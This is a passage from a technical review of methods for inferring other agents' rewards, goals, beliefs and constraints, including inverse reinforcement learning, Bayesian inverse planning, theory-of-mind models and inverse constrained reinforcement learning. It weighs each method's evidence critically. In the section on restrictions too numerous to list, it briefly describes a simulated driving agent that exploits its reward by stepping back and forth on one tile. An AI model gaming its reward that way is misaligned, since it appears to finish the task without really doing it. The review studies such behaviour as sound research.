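When several agents act together, the value of an action depends on what the others do. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, adapted IQ-Learn to this case by averaging each agent's Q over the other agents' policies. They compared their method, MAMQL, with a version of IQ-Learn that takes every agent's action as input but does no averaging. The table gives average rewards:

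| Task | Expert | MAMQL | IQ-Learn without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gems (two agents collect gems alone or together) | 14.42 | 13.05 | 11.45 |
| Overcooked (two cooks make soup) | 24.3 | 13.23 | 8.48 |
| Highway-Env (four cars cross an intersection) | 1.72 | 1.71 | 0.31 |

MAMQL nearly matched the experts in two of the tasks but earned only about half their reward in Overcooked. All the experts were trained programs, and Haynam and colleagues caution that people may have biases the Boltzmann rule cannot capture.

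Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, allowed for the possibility that the other agent may be modelling the observer too. In their model, each player has a value for every joint state (the combination of both players' positions). A first-order player assumes that the other moves aimlessly. A second-order player calculates its values by assuming that the other is first-order, a third-order player assumes that the other is second-order, and so on. A player does best at one order above the other, so two players who both know this could keep raising their orders for ever. The model prevents this by setting a limit, K, on the order a player believes the other can have, so the player's own order never exceeds K + 1. Within that limit, the player infers the other's order from its moves, much as an observer with a library of types would.

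In the Stag Hunt, knowing the other hunter's payoffs is not enough to predict what it will do. In a simulation of the model with 16 positions in a row, two low-order players both went for the rabbit, while two high-order players cooperated to catch the stag, although the payoffs were the same. A first-order player values the stag only if the other hunter happens to be well placed, whereas a high-order player expects the other hunter to come to the stag.

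Six people then played a version of the game in a grid maze, each for 40 rounds, with a computer as the other hunter. A hunter earned 10 points for catching a rabbit. Trapping the stag took both hunters and earned each of them 20 points, and hunters lost a point every turn. One computer agent played at order 1 and went for rabbits unless both hunters were close to the stag. The other played at order 5 and chased the stag even when a rabbit was nearby. Yoshida and colleagues compared eight models in which the human played at a fixed order with eight in which the human inferred the computer's order and adjusted. The adjusting models fit the moves better, and the best of them had a K of 5. In a typical case, the person identified the order of each computer agent and played one order above it.

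The experiment supports the claim that people adjusted to their partners, though it had only six subjects. It is weaker evidence that people can reason to exactly five levels, because the computer agents never went above order 5, so no subject needed to go above order 6, and the value functions in the simulated game were almost identical from order 4 upwards. The model also covers a narrower task than most observers face. As Ruiz-Serra and Harré point out, it assumes that the players already know each other's rewards, so they need to infer only each other's sophistication.

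Yoshida and colleagues also show that, once play has settled, two unsophisticated players with suitably altruistic rewards would have the same values as two selfish but sophisticated ones. A hunter might therefore value the stag because it expects help or because it cares about the other hunter's payoff. To find out which, an observer has to see whether the hunter changes its strategy when its partner behaves differently.

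### When the values go out of date

The main weakness of a value function is that it combines the reward with the dynamics, the discount factor, the available actions and the target's expectations about others. If any of these changes, the old values may be wrong, and they don't show what each part contributed.

Suppose the target that prefers the berry can either pass the gate or stay and collect something worth 1.2. From its past choices, the observer has correctly estimated that passing is worth 0.882 more than staying, and it predicts that the target will pass with probability 0.707. Then one thing changes, and the target knows about it. With the temperature still at 1, the target's behaviour becomes:

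| Change | Actual chance of passing the gate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.707 |
| Passing fails half the time and ends the episode with nothing | 0.460 |
| The discount factor falls to 0.5 | 0.489 |
| The right-hand path closes | 0.426 |
| Another agent will take the berry first half the time | 0.580 |
| The target comes to like the berry only as much as the apple | 0.580 |

The old values still predict 0.707 in every case. The last two changes have the same effect because each halves the expected reward for going right, from 2 to 1. If the observer watches long enough after either change, it can re-estimate the values correctly, but it will not learn whether the cause was a rival or a change in the target's tastes.

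For short-range prediction in a stable setting, the observer can ignore both the level of the target's values and their causes, because the estimated gap between the values stays correct as long as the target faces the same choice under the same conditions. But a count of the target's choices would then predict just as well, because the Boltzmann rule converts choice frequencies into value gaps and back without losing information.

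Values can still help when data are scarce. The Bellman equation links each state's value to the values of the states that follow it, so evidence from one state also limits what the values can be elsewhere. In Overcooked, copying the experts' recorded actions scored 0.01 and MAMQL scored 13.23, though MAMQL could also practise in the game. If conditions change, the observer has to recover the reward from the old values and work out what the target would do now.

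## Inferring the other agent's reward function

Most of the changes that made the old values wrong at the gate did not change the target's reward function. The discount factor fell, or a path closed, but the apple was still worth 1 and the berry 2. An observer that knows these rewards and learns of the change can work out the new behaviour without watching the target again. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, passing the gate is worth 0.5 × 2.313 = 1.157, against 1.2 for staying, so the observer correctly predicts that the target will pass with probability 0.489. Its predictions would be wrong only if the target's rewards changed.

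A reward function is also compact. In ToMnet's 11 × 11 mazes, four numbers for the objects and one for the penalty per move define an agent's rewards in every maze. A policy for a single maze can take 484 numbers, four for each of the 121 squares. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* adds that policies alone make it hard to see whether teammates' preferences conflict.

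To infer the target's reward function, the observer has to know how the target's environment works and how the target chooses actions based on its rewards. Even then, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for IRL. They assumed that the target acts optimally and worked out which reward functions would make its policy optimal. Let the reward depend only on the state, and write it as a vector R. Let T\* be the matrix of transition probabilities under the target's policy and Tₐ the matrix if it takes action a instead. The policy is optimal if, for every action a,

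(T\* − Tₐ)(I − γT\*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix adds up discounted future visits to each state, so multiplying it by R gives the value of every state under the policy. The condition then means that a single deviation never leads to somewhere better.

For a target that always goes right at the fork, this reduces to R(berry) ≥ R(apple). Zero for both satisfies it, because an agent with no preferences cannot make a mistake. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that makes deviations as costly as possible, with a cap on its size and a penalty λ on large rewards. Ruiz-Serra and Harré give the formula, which at the fork tells the observer to maximise

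R(berry) − R(apple) − λ( |R(berry)| + |R(apple)| ).

If λ is below 1, the berry gets the highest reward the cap allows and the apple the lowest. If λ is above 1, both get zero. The heuristic determines everything about these rewards except the direction of the preference, which comes from the target's behaviour.

The optimality assumption causes more trouble. If the target goes left even once, the only rewards that still fit are those that value the two fruits equally, since an optimal agent sometimes picks one fruit and sometimes the other only if it is indifferent between them.

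*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that a learner can do nearly as well as an expert without finding the expert's reward function. The paper describes states by features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. A policy that collects the same average amount of each feature as the expert then earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. This is enough to imitate the expert, but an observer that wants to predict what the expert will do in a new environment still needs the weights.

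### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many different patterns of behaviour produce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the one that matches the observed totals and is otherwise as random as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives each path ζ the probability

P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ),

where f lists the feature totals along the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The product θ·f is the path's total reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path 2.718 times likelier. The observer then looks for the weights under which the observed paths are most probable, by following the gradient

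∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ|θ) f,

where f̃ is the average of the observed feature totals and the sum is the average that the current weights predict. If the target eats more berries than predicted, the weight on berries goes up, and the process stops when the two averages match.

Suppose the target goes right, to the berry, 73 times out of 100, and the features are the numbers of apples and berries eaten. With both weights at zero, the predicted average is half a berry per episode, so the gradient for berries is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23. The process ends with the berry's weight 0.99 above the apple's, the same gap that the ratio of choices gave. So for a single choice, this method tells us no more than reading values from frequencies. It helps when many states share the same features, because a choice in one state is evidence about the others.

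It also treats longer paths differently from a simple use of the Boltzmann rule. Suppose three routes from A to B are equally good, and two of them share their first road. An observer that applies the Boltzmann rule to optimal values at each junction gives the separate route a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route 1/3. (Without discounting, the soft Bellman equation also gives 1/3, because it credits the shared road for having two good continuations.)

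Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The states were over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features covered the type of road, its speed and lanes, and the turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from the start and destination:

| Method | Share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
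|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier IRL method | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann rule at each junction, likeliest route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| The same learned costs, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The gain over the next-best method is statistically significant but small. For an observer, it matters more that one set of weights predicted trips to many different destinations. A count of how often drivers turn left at a junction could not do this, because that choice depends on where they are going. However, the city and the drivers stayed the same, and the weights describe the drivers as a group.

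### Bayesian inverse planning

After three moves right, an observer using maximum-entropy IRL becomes certain that the target prefers the berry, unless it restrains the weights. A Bayesian observer instead keeps a probability for each hypothesis. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people do something like this when they watch others act. For each possible goal, a planner computes the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with that goal would take the observed actions. The observer then applies Bayes' rule and averages its predictions over the goals, as it would with a library of types, but it lists only the goals. The planner generates the policies, including policies for new environments.

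Suppose the observer considers only the indifferent target and the one that prefers the berry, and sees three moves right:

| | Indifferent | Prefers berry |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of three moves right | 0.125 | 0.391 |
| Posterior probability | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Chance of going right after the fruits are swapped | 0.5 | 0.269 |

The observer predicts a fourth move right with probability 0.675. If somebody swaps the fruits, this falls to 0.325, so the observer expects the target to follow the berry. (If it also allowed for a target that cannot go left, the prediction after the swap would return to 0.770.)

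The evidence builds up slowly. Each move right multiplies the odds that the target prefers the berry by 1.46, and each move left multiplies them by 0.54. If it does prefer the berry, the odds will take about 27 moves, on average, to reach 20 to 1.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared this kind of model with human judgements. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot representing an alien move through a maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. They rated two goals about equally while the path suited both equally well, and became confident once the alien turned towards one. A model in which the alien could change its goal matched these ratings better than one with a fixed goal, one with subgoals, or a rule based only on the last move.

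These models assumed that the alien could see the whole maze. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed this assumption by using a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the world and acts on its beliefs about the rest. The observer infers the agent's beliefs and desires together, from what the agent could see and what it then did.

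In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, even though the Mexican truck wasn't there, and Lebanese food least. They also judged that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

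Sixteen participants rated the agent's desires and initial beliefs in a range of such scenarios. The researchers averaged the ratings and compared them with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations over 73 scenarios:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent already knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
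| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Grouping the scenarios into seven types raised the full model's correlations to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. The second model's failure supports the point that an observer who ignores false beliefs will also misjudge desires.

The high figure for desires overstates how closely the model fits people's ratings, because it comes from differences between the seven types of scenario. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires had almost no relation to the ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). The motion cues predicted beliefs about as well as the full model, though they needed ten fitted weights. The researchers also left out five of their original 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved as the student did in them. The student was an animation with no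 real desires, so the experiment measured only whether the model agrees with people, not whether either is right.

A second experiment came closer to testing accuracy, because the question had a factual answer. People had to infer the locations of three food carts from the path of an agent whose preferences they knew. The model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for motion cues. This still measures agreement with people rather than accuracy, but it shows that the same model can use an agent's behaviour to learn about the world.

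### Targets that plan imperfectly

The simplest way to allow for mistakes is to raise the temperature. This makes almost any behaviour possible, but Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum note that the model then explains no particular behaviour well. In their example, a woman stops in the street and runs back the way she came. An observer who assumes that her goal is fixed can only conclude that she is acting erratically. A model that allows goals to change, or to include errands on the way, explains her behaviour better.

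Other mistakes happen because the target cannot plan far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied how to infer the goals of such agents in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). A boundedly rational agent does the best it can with limited thinking, so the observer has to model the agent's limited planning as well as its goal.

In the gate example, a target stays on the near side three times, collecting 1.2 each time. A target that plans fully stays with probability 0.293 if it prefers the berry and 0.420 if it is indifferent, so an observer that assumes full planning assigns a probability of 0.75 to indifference. But a target that looks only one step ahead ignores the fruit and compares 1.2 with 0, so it stays with probability 0.769 whether or not it prefers the berry. If the observer gives equal prior probability to both planning depths, it becomes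 90% sure that the target is short-sighted and assigns a probability of only 0.52 to indifference. It has learned something about how the target plans and, correctly, almost nothing about what it likes.

The extra hypotheses require more computation, because each combination of goal and planning depth needs its own simulation. They also make the goal harder to infer, since a short-sighted target that likes berries can behave exactly like one that doesn't. The observer could tell them apart only by seeing the target at the fork, where one step of planning is enough for its preference to affect its choice.

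### Teammates who do not know each other's goals

Inferring rewards in a team is harder because each member's behaviour depends on what it thinks the others want. Many methods assume that the members already know each other's rewards. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* presents a method, MIRL-ToM, that does not make this assumption. It starts with a list of reward profiles that a teammate might have and uses Bayes' rule to estimate what each member would have believed about the other at each step. It then runs maximum-entropy IRL separately for each member, simulating the teammate according to those beliefs.

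The experimenters tested MIRL-ToM on two simulated agents, a Medic and an Explorer, that search a grid for victims. Both have to be present to evacuate one. The method received 16 recorded missions of 25 steps each. In one test the list of profiles included the teammate's true rewards, and in another it contained only rough approximations:

| Reward weight | True | Learned, true profile listed | Learned, only rough profiles |
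|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: waiting | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: answering calls for help | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: searching | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* claims that the learned weights reflect the relative importance of some features. The results support this only weakly, because evacuation was the Explorer's highest priority but came last or second in the learned weights. The weights reproduced the recorded behaviour much better than they recovered the priorities. With rough profiles, the Medic's feature totals differed from the recorded ones by 4.50, compared with 2.38 for an agent with the true rewards and 30.55 for one with the opposite rewards. The behaviour also matched well when the recorded agents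 had started out unsure of each other's goals and learned during the mission. When the method assumed that each agent believed its teammate had the opposite goals, the weights never converged.

These results weaken the case for inferring a reward function in one respect. A reward function's advantage is that it predicts behaviour in new situations, but the experiment compared behaviour only in the original task, where the wrong weights did little harm. Those weights could easily produce wrong predictions in a task that forced the Explorer to choose between a call for help and a victim ready for evacuation.

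### Using oneself as the model

An observer that can already plan for itself can reuse that ability to model how others plan, with little extra work. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea in a method called Self Other-Modeling. The observer's neural network takes in the state of the game, the observer's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and outputs an action. To improve the guess, the observer runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts the guess so that the network assigns a higher probability to the other player's last action.

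Self Other-Modeling was tested on three grid games. In the coin game, each of two players has a secret colour, and there are three colours of coin. Both players earn the square of the number of coins collected in one player's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in the third colour. Self Other-Modeling learned to collect more coins in its partner's colour than in the third. Two rival methods correctly predicted the partner's next action about half the time but collected these two kinds of coin equally often, so they could not use their partial model of the partner's behaviour to infer its goal.

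Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of its games against the rivals in the recipe game, where two players compete for scarce ingredients. Its lead was smaller in the door game, where one player must stand on a switch to open a door for the other. Across the games, it identified the other player's goal correctly in roughly 60–80% of episodes. An observer can use its own network to interpret both roles only if it has learned to play both.

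In all three games, the other players had learned the same task in much the same way, and their goals came from a short known list, so the observer only had to find out which goal the other player had. Raileanu and colleagues leave the study of players with different actions, rewards or strategies to future work.

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) proposes giving AI systems a built-in motive for kindness, defined as maximising another individual's reward. Since a system doesn't know that reward, Hewson assumes that it is the same as the system's own and that the other individual would act as the system would. In a conversation, a language model would write a reply, write the other person's next message itself, swap the names and score the result with its own reward function. Training would then favour replies that lead to high scores. Hewson reports no experiments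 and concedes that people's goals will differ greatly from the model's.

The two methods differ in how similar they assume the target is to the observer. Suppose the observer prefers the apple and sees the target go right to the berry three times. With Self Other-Modeling, the observer uses its own planning to model the target but infers the target's goal, so it will conclude that the target probably wants the berry. Hewson's method assumes that the target shares the observer's reward, and has no step for correcting that assumption from the target's choices. The observer will keep predicting that the target wants the apple and will try to help by giving it one.

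Even when the observer infers the goal, the shortcut fails if the target plans, perceives or moves differently. Suppose the observer has a temperature of 0.25 and assumes the target has the same temperature, but the target's is 1. If the target goes right 73.1% of the time, the observer will infer that the berry is worth only 0.25 more than the apple, when it is worth 1 more. If the apple then gets a bonus of 1, the observer will expect the target to go right about 5% of the time, but it will go right half the time. If the target can't turn left, an observer that can turn left and assumes the target can too will mistake this for a preference for the berry.

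### Values that behaviour never shows

Even when interpreted perfectly, behaviour reveals the target's preferences only about outcomes it has had a chance to choose or avoid. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. He gives the example that he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never been in a situation where his behaviour would show this. An AI system that can affect many outcomes would need to know people's attitudes to many such cases, including disasters that have never happened.

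His solution is to infer values from other values. Suppose Miriam doesn't want flu and believes that a vaccine prevents it. An observer that knows this can infer that she will value being vaccinated. It can also reason backwards from seeing her get the vaccine to her wish to avoid flu. He proposes that the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects, and the impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of each. If Miriam puts flu at −10 and good health at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth −1 − (−3) = 2 to her. If she thinks she is already immune, it is worth nothing.

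De Font-Reaulx blames the neglect of this structure on IRL, which he thinks would naturally conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A badly specified model would make this mistake, but IRL doesn't have to. Passing the gate has a reward of 0 but a value of 2.082, because it leads to the fork. If the observer's MDP includes flu and the vaccine's effect on it, a reward for staying healthy explains Miriam's choice in the same way. A reward for the vaccine itself would explain this choice equally well, but watching whether she also avoids people who are ill would help to distinguish the two. He accepts that reinforcement learning has the tools to represent such relations and wants IRL to use them.

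IRL also has its own way to value things nobody has chosen. The weights that Ziebart and colleagues learned assign a cost to every road in Pittsburgh, including roads that no driver in the data used, because each road is a combination of familiar features. This fails when a new outcome has no familiar features. The proposal adds something in that case, because an observer could still reason from the outcome's effects.

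How much the method adds depends on how many things people value for their own sake. His list of human values includes fast cars, freedom of speech and a goal for Liverpool. If each has its own r(o), the observer can't find it by reasoning about causes and must infer it from behaviour. He cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain compares options in a common currency of value, but a common currency is compatible with thousands of separate basic values. The method should therefore work best for outcomes that threaten something nearly everybody needs, such as health, including the catastrophes he is most concerned about. It should work less well for matters of taste, and for outcomes that help one basic value and harm another, since the observer must then know how the person weighs the two.

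The formula also needs a correction, because an observer that used it as written would exaggerate how much people care about remote causes. Suppose the vaccine certainly keeps Miriam healthy, and being healthy certainly gets her to a concert worth 1, with nothing else at stake. Being healthy is then worth 1, but the formula gives being ill a value of −1, so the vaccine's value is 1 − (−1) = 2. Each further link in the chain doubles the value again. Ordinary expected values avoid this error, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

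De Font-Reaulx's evidence is that people can predict the values of strangers, such as their dislike of scorpions in the bedroom, and he offers no experiment. An observer could make the same prediction just from knowing that nearly everyone dislikes scorpions, so the example doesn't show which kind of inference people use. A better test would ask people about unfamiliar outcomes whose effects they understand, then change what they believe about those effects. If Miriam learns that the vaccine doesn't work, an observer that reasons from her other values should predict that she will stop wanting it, while one that has only recorded her past choices should not.

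## Inferring what the other agent cannot or will not do

An observer that infers a reward function has to know which actions the target could have taken. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the observer instead usually takes the reward function as known, and infers the target's restrictions from the occasions on which the target passes up reward. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach its goal quickly and can cross either of two bridges. The agent takes the upper bridge, although that route is longer, because a lion is standing at the lower one. An observer that knows the agent is in a hurry can conclude that it has some reason to avoid the lower bridge, even if the observer doesn't know about the lion.

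The target may never take an action because it is unable to or because a rule forbids it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a general model of cars that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². A particular car may never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerate faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both limits remove behaviour from the record, and the paper's method treats them alike. The difference matters to a partner that wants the target to make an exception, because in an emergency the driver could break the speed limit but could not make the car accelerate faster.

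### Four kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Example | Effect on the decision problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing action | A robot with a broken wheel cannot turn left | The action disappears from A(s) in every state |
| Forbidden state | A robot must stay out of a flooded room | Every action that leads there disappears |
| Limit on accumulated cost | A driver may use a toll road on one trip in ten, on average | No single action disappears, but some policies do |
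| Rule over time | A robot must wait until a light turns green | Whether an action is available depends on the past |

Scobee and Sastry represent missing actions and forbidden states as a set C of forbidden state-action pairs, and delete action a from A(s) whenever (s,a) is in C. They can also forbid a feature, such as any step onto a blue tile. Forbidding a state removes all its actions, so they also delete any action that is certain to lead to a state with no actions, and repeat this until nothing changes. In the gate example, closing both paths at the fork leaves no actions there, so the action of passing the gate is deleted too.

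A limit on accumulated cost has the form

E[ c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ] ≤ ε,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs of successive actions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the constraint hard if ε is the lowest cost possible, which is normally zero. The target can then never take an action that has a cost. If ε is higher, the constraint is soft, and the target may sometimes incur a large cost as long as the average stays within the limit. At the fork, a cost of 1 for going left and an ε of 0.1 would let the target go left up to 10% of the time.

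Rules about what happens over time need a richer language than a fixed set of available actions A(s) for each state. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Suppose the target must not go left until it has gone right once. Its position at the fork doesn't show whether it has already gone right, so no fixed set A(s) can express the rule. Adding a finite automaton to the state solves this by tracking how much of the rule the target has fulfilled. "At the fork, has gone right" and "at the fork, has not gone right" then become different states with different available actions.

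### What a restriction adds to the model

A reward function makes some behaviour less likely, whereas a hard restriction rules it out. In ToMnet's mazes, an agent has five possible moves, so there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of ten moves. If the agent cannot go left, only 4¹⁰ remain, or about 1 million. An observer that knows this can discard 89% of the sequences before considering what the agent wants.

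Restrictions also tend to stay the same when goals change. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that a guest in your kitchen should not break the plates, whether you asked for toast or for clean dishes. An observer that learns this from one task can use it in the next. Because many restrictions come from the environment or the law, an observer can also often learn them from one agent and apply them to another. For example, a driver it has never seen before is probably subject to the same speed limit as the last one.

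This advantage depends on the restriction staying the same. Liu and colleagues describe cars merging on a motorway, where the gap that drivers must leave depends on speed, traffic and weather. A short gap is safe in slow, dense traffic on a dry day. An observer that learned the gap in those conditions would underestimate the gap drivers require in a storm.

### One violation outweighs any amount of compliance

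Over a longer series of moves, the type-based observer at the fork, which starts from equal priors, reaches these probabilities:

| Moves observed | Restricted | Prefers berry | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 right | 0.448 | 0.328 | 0.224 |
| 3 right | 0.660 | 0.258 | 0.082 |
| 10 right | 0.957 | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| 20 right | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 3 right, then 1 left | 0 | 0.627 | 0.373 |
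| 20 right, then 1 left | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The probability of a restriction only ever approaches 1, and a single move left reduces it to zero, however long the target has complied.

The 0.998 figure also depends on which alternatives the observer has considered. Suppose it adds a fourth type that values the berry at 6 and the apple at 1, and so goes right 99.3% of the time. After 20 moves right, the restricted type has a probability of only 0.533 and the new type has 0.466. The observer can be almost sure that the target will go right again, but it can't be sure whether the target has to go right or just strongly prefers the berry.

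A violation is less decisive if the observer sometimes misreads the target's moves. Suppose the observer misreads one move in 20. After recording three moves to the right, it gives the restricted type a probability of 0.641. Recording a move to the left then lowers this to 0.205, not zero. If the observer had recorded ten moves to the right first, the probability would still be 0.755 after the move to the left, because a misreading would be a better explanation than a sudden change of behaviour.

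Soft rules have a similar effect. If the target breaks its rule 5% of the time, the restricted type still has a probability of 0.204 after three moves right and one left. If the rule is a budget that allows the target to go left 10% of the time, the observer has to count left moves. A target that used its whole budget would go left at least three times in ten moves 7% of the time, so three left moves in ten would not be strong evidence against the rule.

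### Finding the constraint that explains the most

At the fork, somebody wrote the restricted type into the library. In a larger environment, the observer has to search for restrictions itself. Scobee and Sastry extend maximum-entropy IRL to do this. Given a set of constraints C, the probability of a path ξ is

P(ξ|C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise,

where R(ξ) is the path's total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that obey C. The reward function and the observed paths are fixed, so the observer can raise the likelihood of what it saw only by lowering Z(C), which means forbidding paths. It must not forbid a path the target took, because the likelihood would then be zero. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from paths the target did not take. If it removes a total of p, each observed path becomes 1/(1 − p) times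 as likely. For a target that likes both fruits equally, forbidding left removes half the probability and raises the likelihood of three moves right from 0.125 to 1.

If the observer could forbid any combination of states and actions, it would forbid everything the target had not done. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only constraints on a single state, action or feature, and adding them one at a time:

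1. The observer works out how the target would behave, given its reward function and the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate constraint, it calculates the probability that the target's path would break it at least once.
3. It discards any candidate that an observed path breaks, and picks the one with the highest probability from the rest.
4. If this constraint improves the fit by more than a set threshold, the observer adds it and returns to step 1. Otherwise it stops.

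This greedy search can miss the best combination of constraints, but after i rounds it has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i constraints would have removed. This minimum is 75% after two rounds and never falls below 63%.

Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted distributions of paths. Each new constraint improves it by −log(1 − p), where p is the share of the remaining probability that the constraint removes. They chose a threshold of 0.1, so the observer accepts any constraint that no observed path breaks and that removes more than 9.5% of the remaining probability. This rule does not depend on the number of observed paths, so the observer can accept a constraint on little evidence. At the fork, an observer that knows the target prefers the berry would conclude after a single move right that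 the left-hand path is closed, because closing it removes 26.9% of the probability. A Bayesian observer that started with even odds on the path being closed would be only 58% sure. This weakness shrinks with more data, because fewer harmless states go unvisited by chance. In simulations, the share of false constraints fell as the number of observed paths rose.

In one simulation, agents crossed a 9 × 9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 paths, the algorithm correctly found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed. Missing the ban does no harm in this task, but an observer would make wrong predictions if the same agents later had a goal up and to the left.

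Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward function by applying maximum-entropy IRL to walks through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then detected an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. Learning the rewards first is practical for an observer that can watch the target before the restriction applies.

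Without such a period, an error in the assumed rewards can look like a restriction. Suppose the observer assumes that the target likes both fruits equally, but the berry is worth 3 more. The target goes right 95% of the time, so there is an 86% chance that its first three moves are all to the right. If they are, the observer will wrongly infer that the other path is closed.

### Restrictions too numerous to list

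A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the observer can't list every possible constraint. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network, ζ(s,a), whose output is close to 1 if the target may take action a in state s and close to 0 if it may not. They train the network by following the gradient

∇L = (average of ∇ log ζ over observed paths) − (average of ∇ log ζ over simulated paths).

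The simulated paths come from a policy that seeks the target's reward while almost completely respecting the network's current constraints. Training raises ζ for actions that the target takes more often than the simulated agent, and lowers it for those that the simulated agent takes more often. If the target is known to like both fruits equally, the simulated agent at first goes left half the time. The target never goes left, so ζ falls for left and rises for right until the simulated agent also stops going left and the two averages match. Another term in the training objective pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere to discourage unnecessary constraints.

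One test of the method used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 113 numbers. The robot earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Moving backwards was easier than moving forwards, but a rule forbade the robot to go more than a set distance backwards. With the method, the robot learned to match the performance of an expert that knew the rule.

In another test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track, collecting a reward each time it reached a marked tile. Without constraints, it stepped back and forth on one tile and collected more reward than it would have by driving around the track. After learning constraints from an expert that drove properly, the agent also drove around the track.

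These results show that the learned constraints produce the right behaviour, but the constraints themselves could still be wrong. A version of GAIL that Anwar and colleagues adapted for comparison did just as well on both tests, yet its constraints were much too strict when applied to other robots.

### Why one task is not enough

Inferring constraints that are too strict is a general problem. A simulated agent that behaves partly at random will eventually visit every state it can reach, while the real target visits only those that suit its goal. The constraint that best separates the two agents therefore forbids every state the target did not visit, including harmless ones. Kim and colleagues address this by watching experts carry out several tasks with different known rewards but the same restrictions.

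They treat learning as a game between two players. For each task, the policy player looks for the policy that earns the most reward while obeying the current constraint. The constraint player then chooses a single cost function c for all the tasks, so as to maximise

Σ [ J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c) ],

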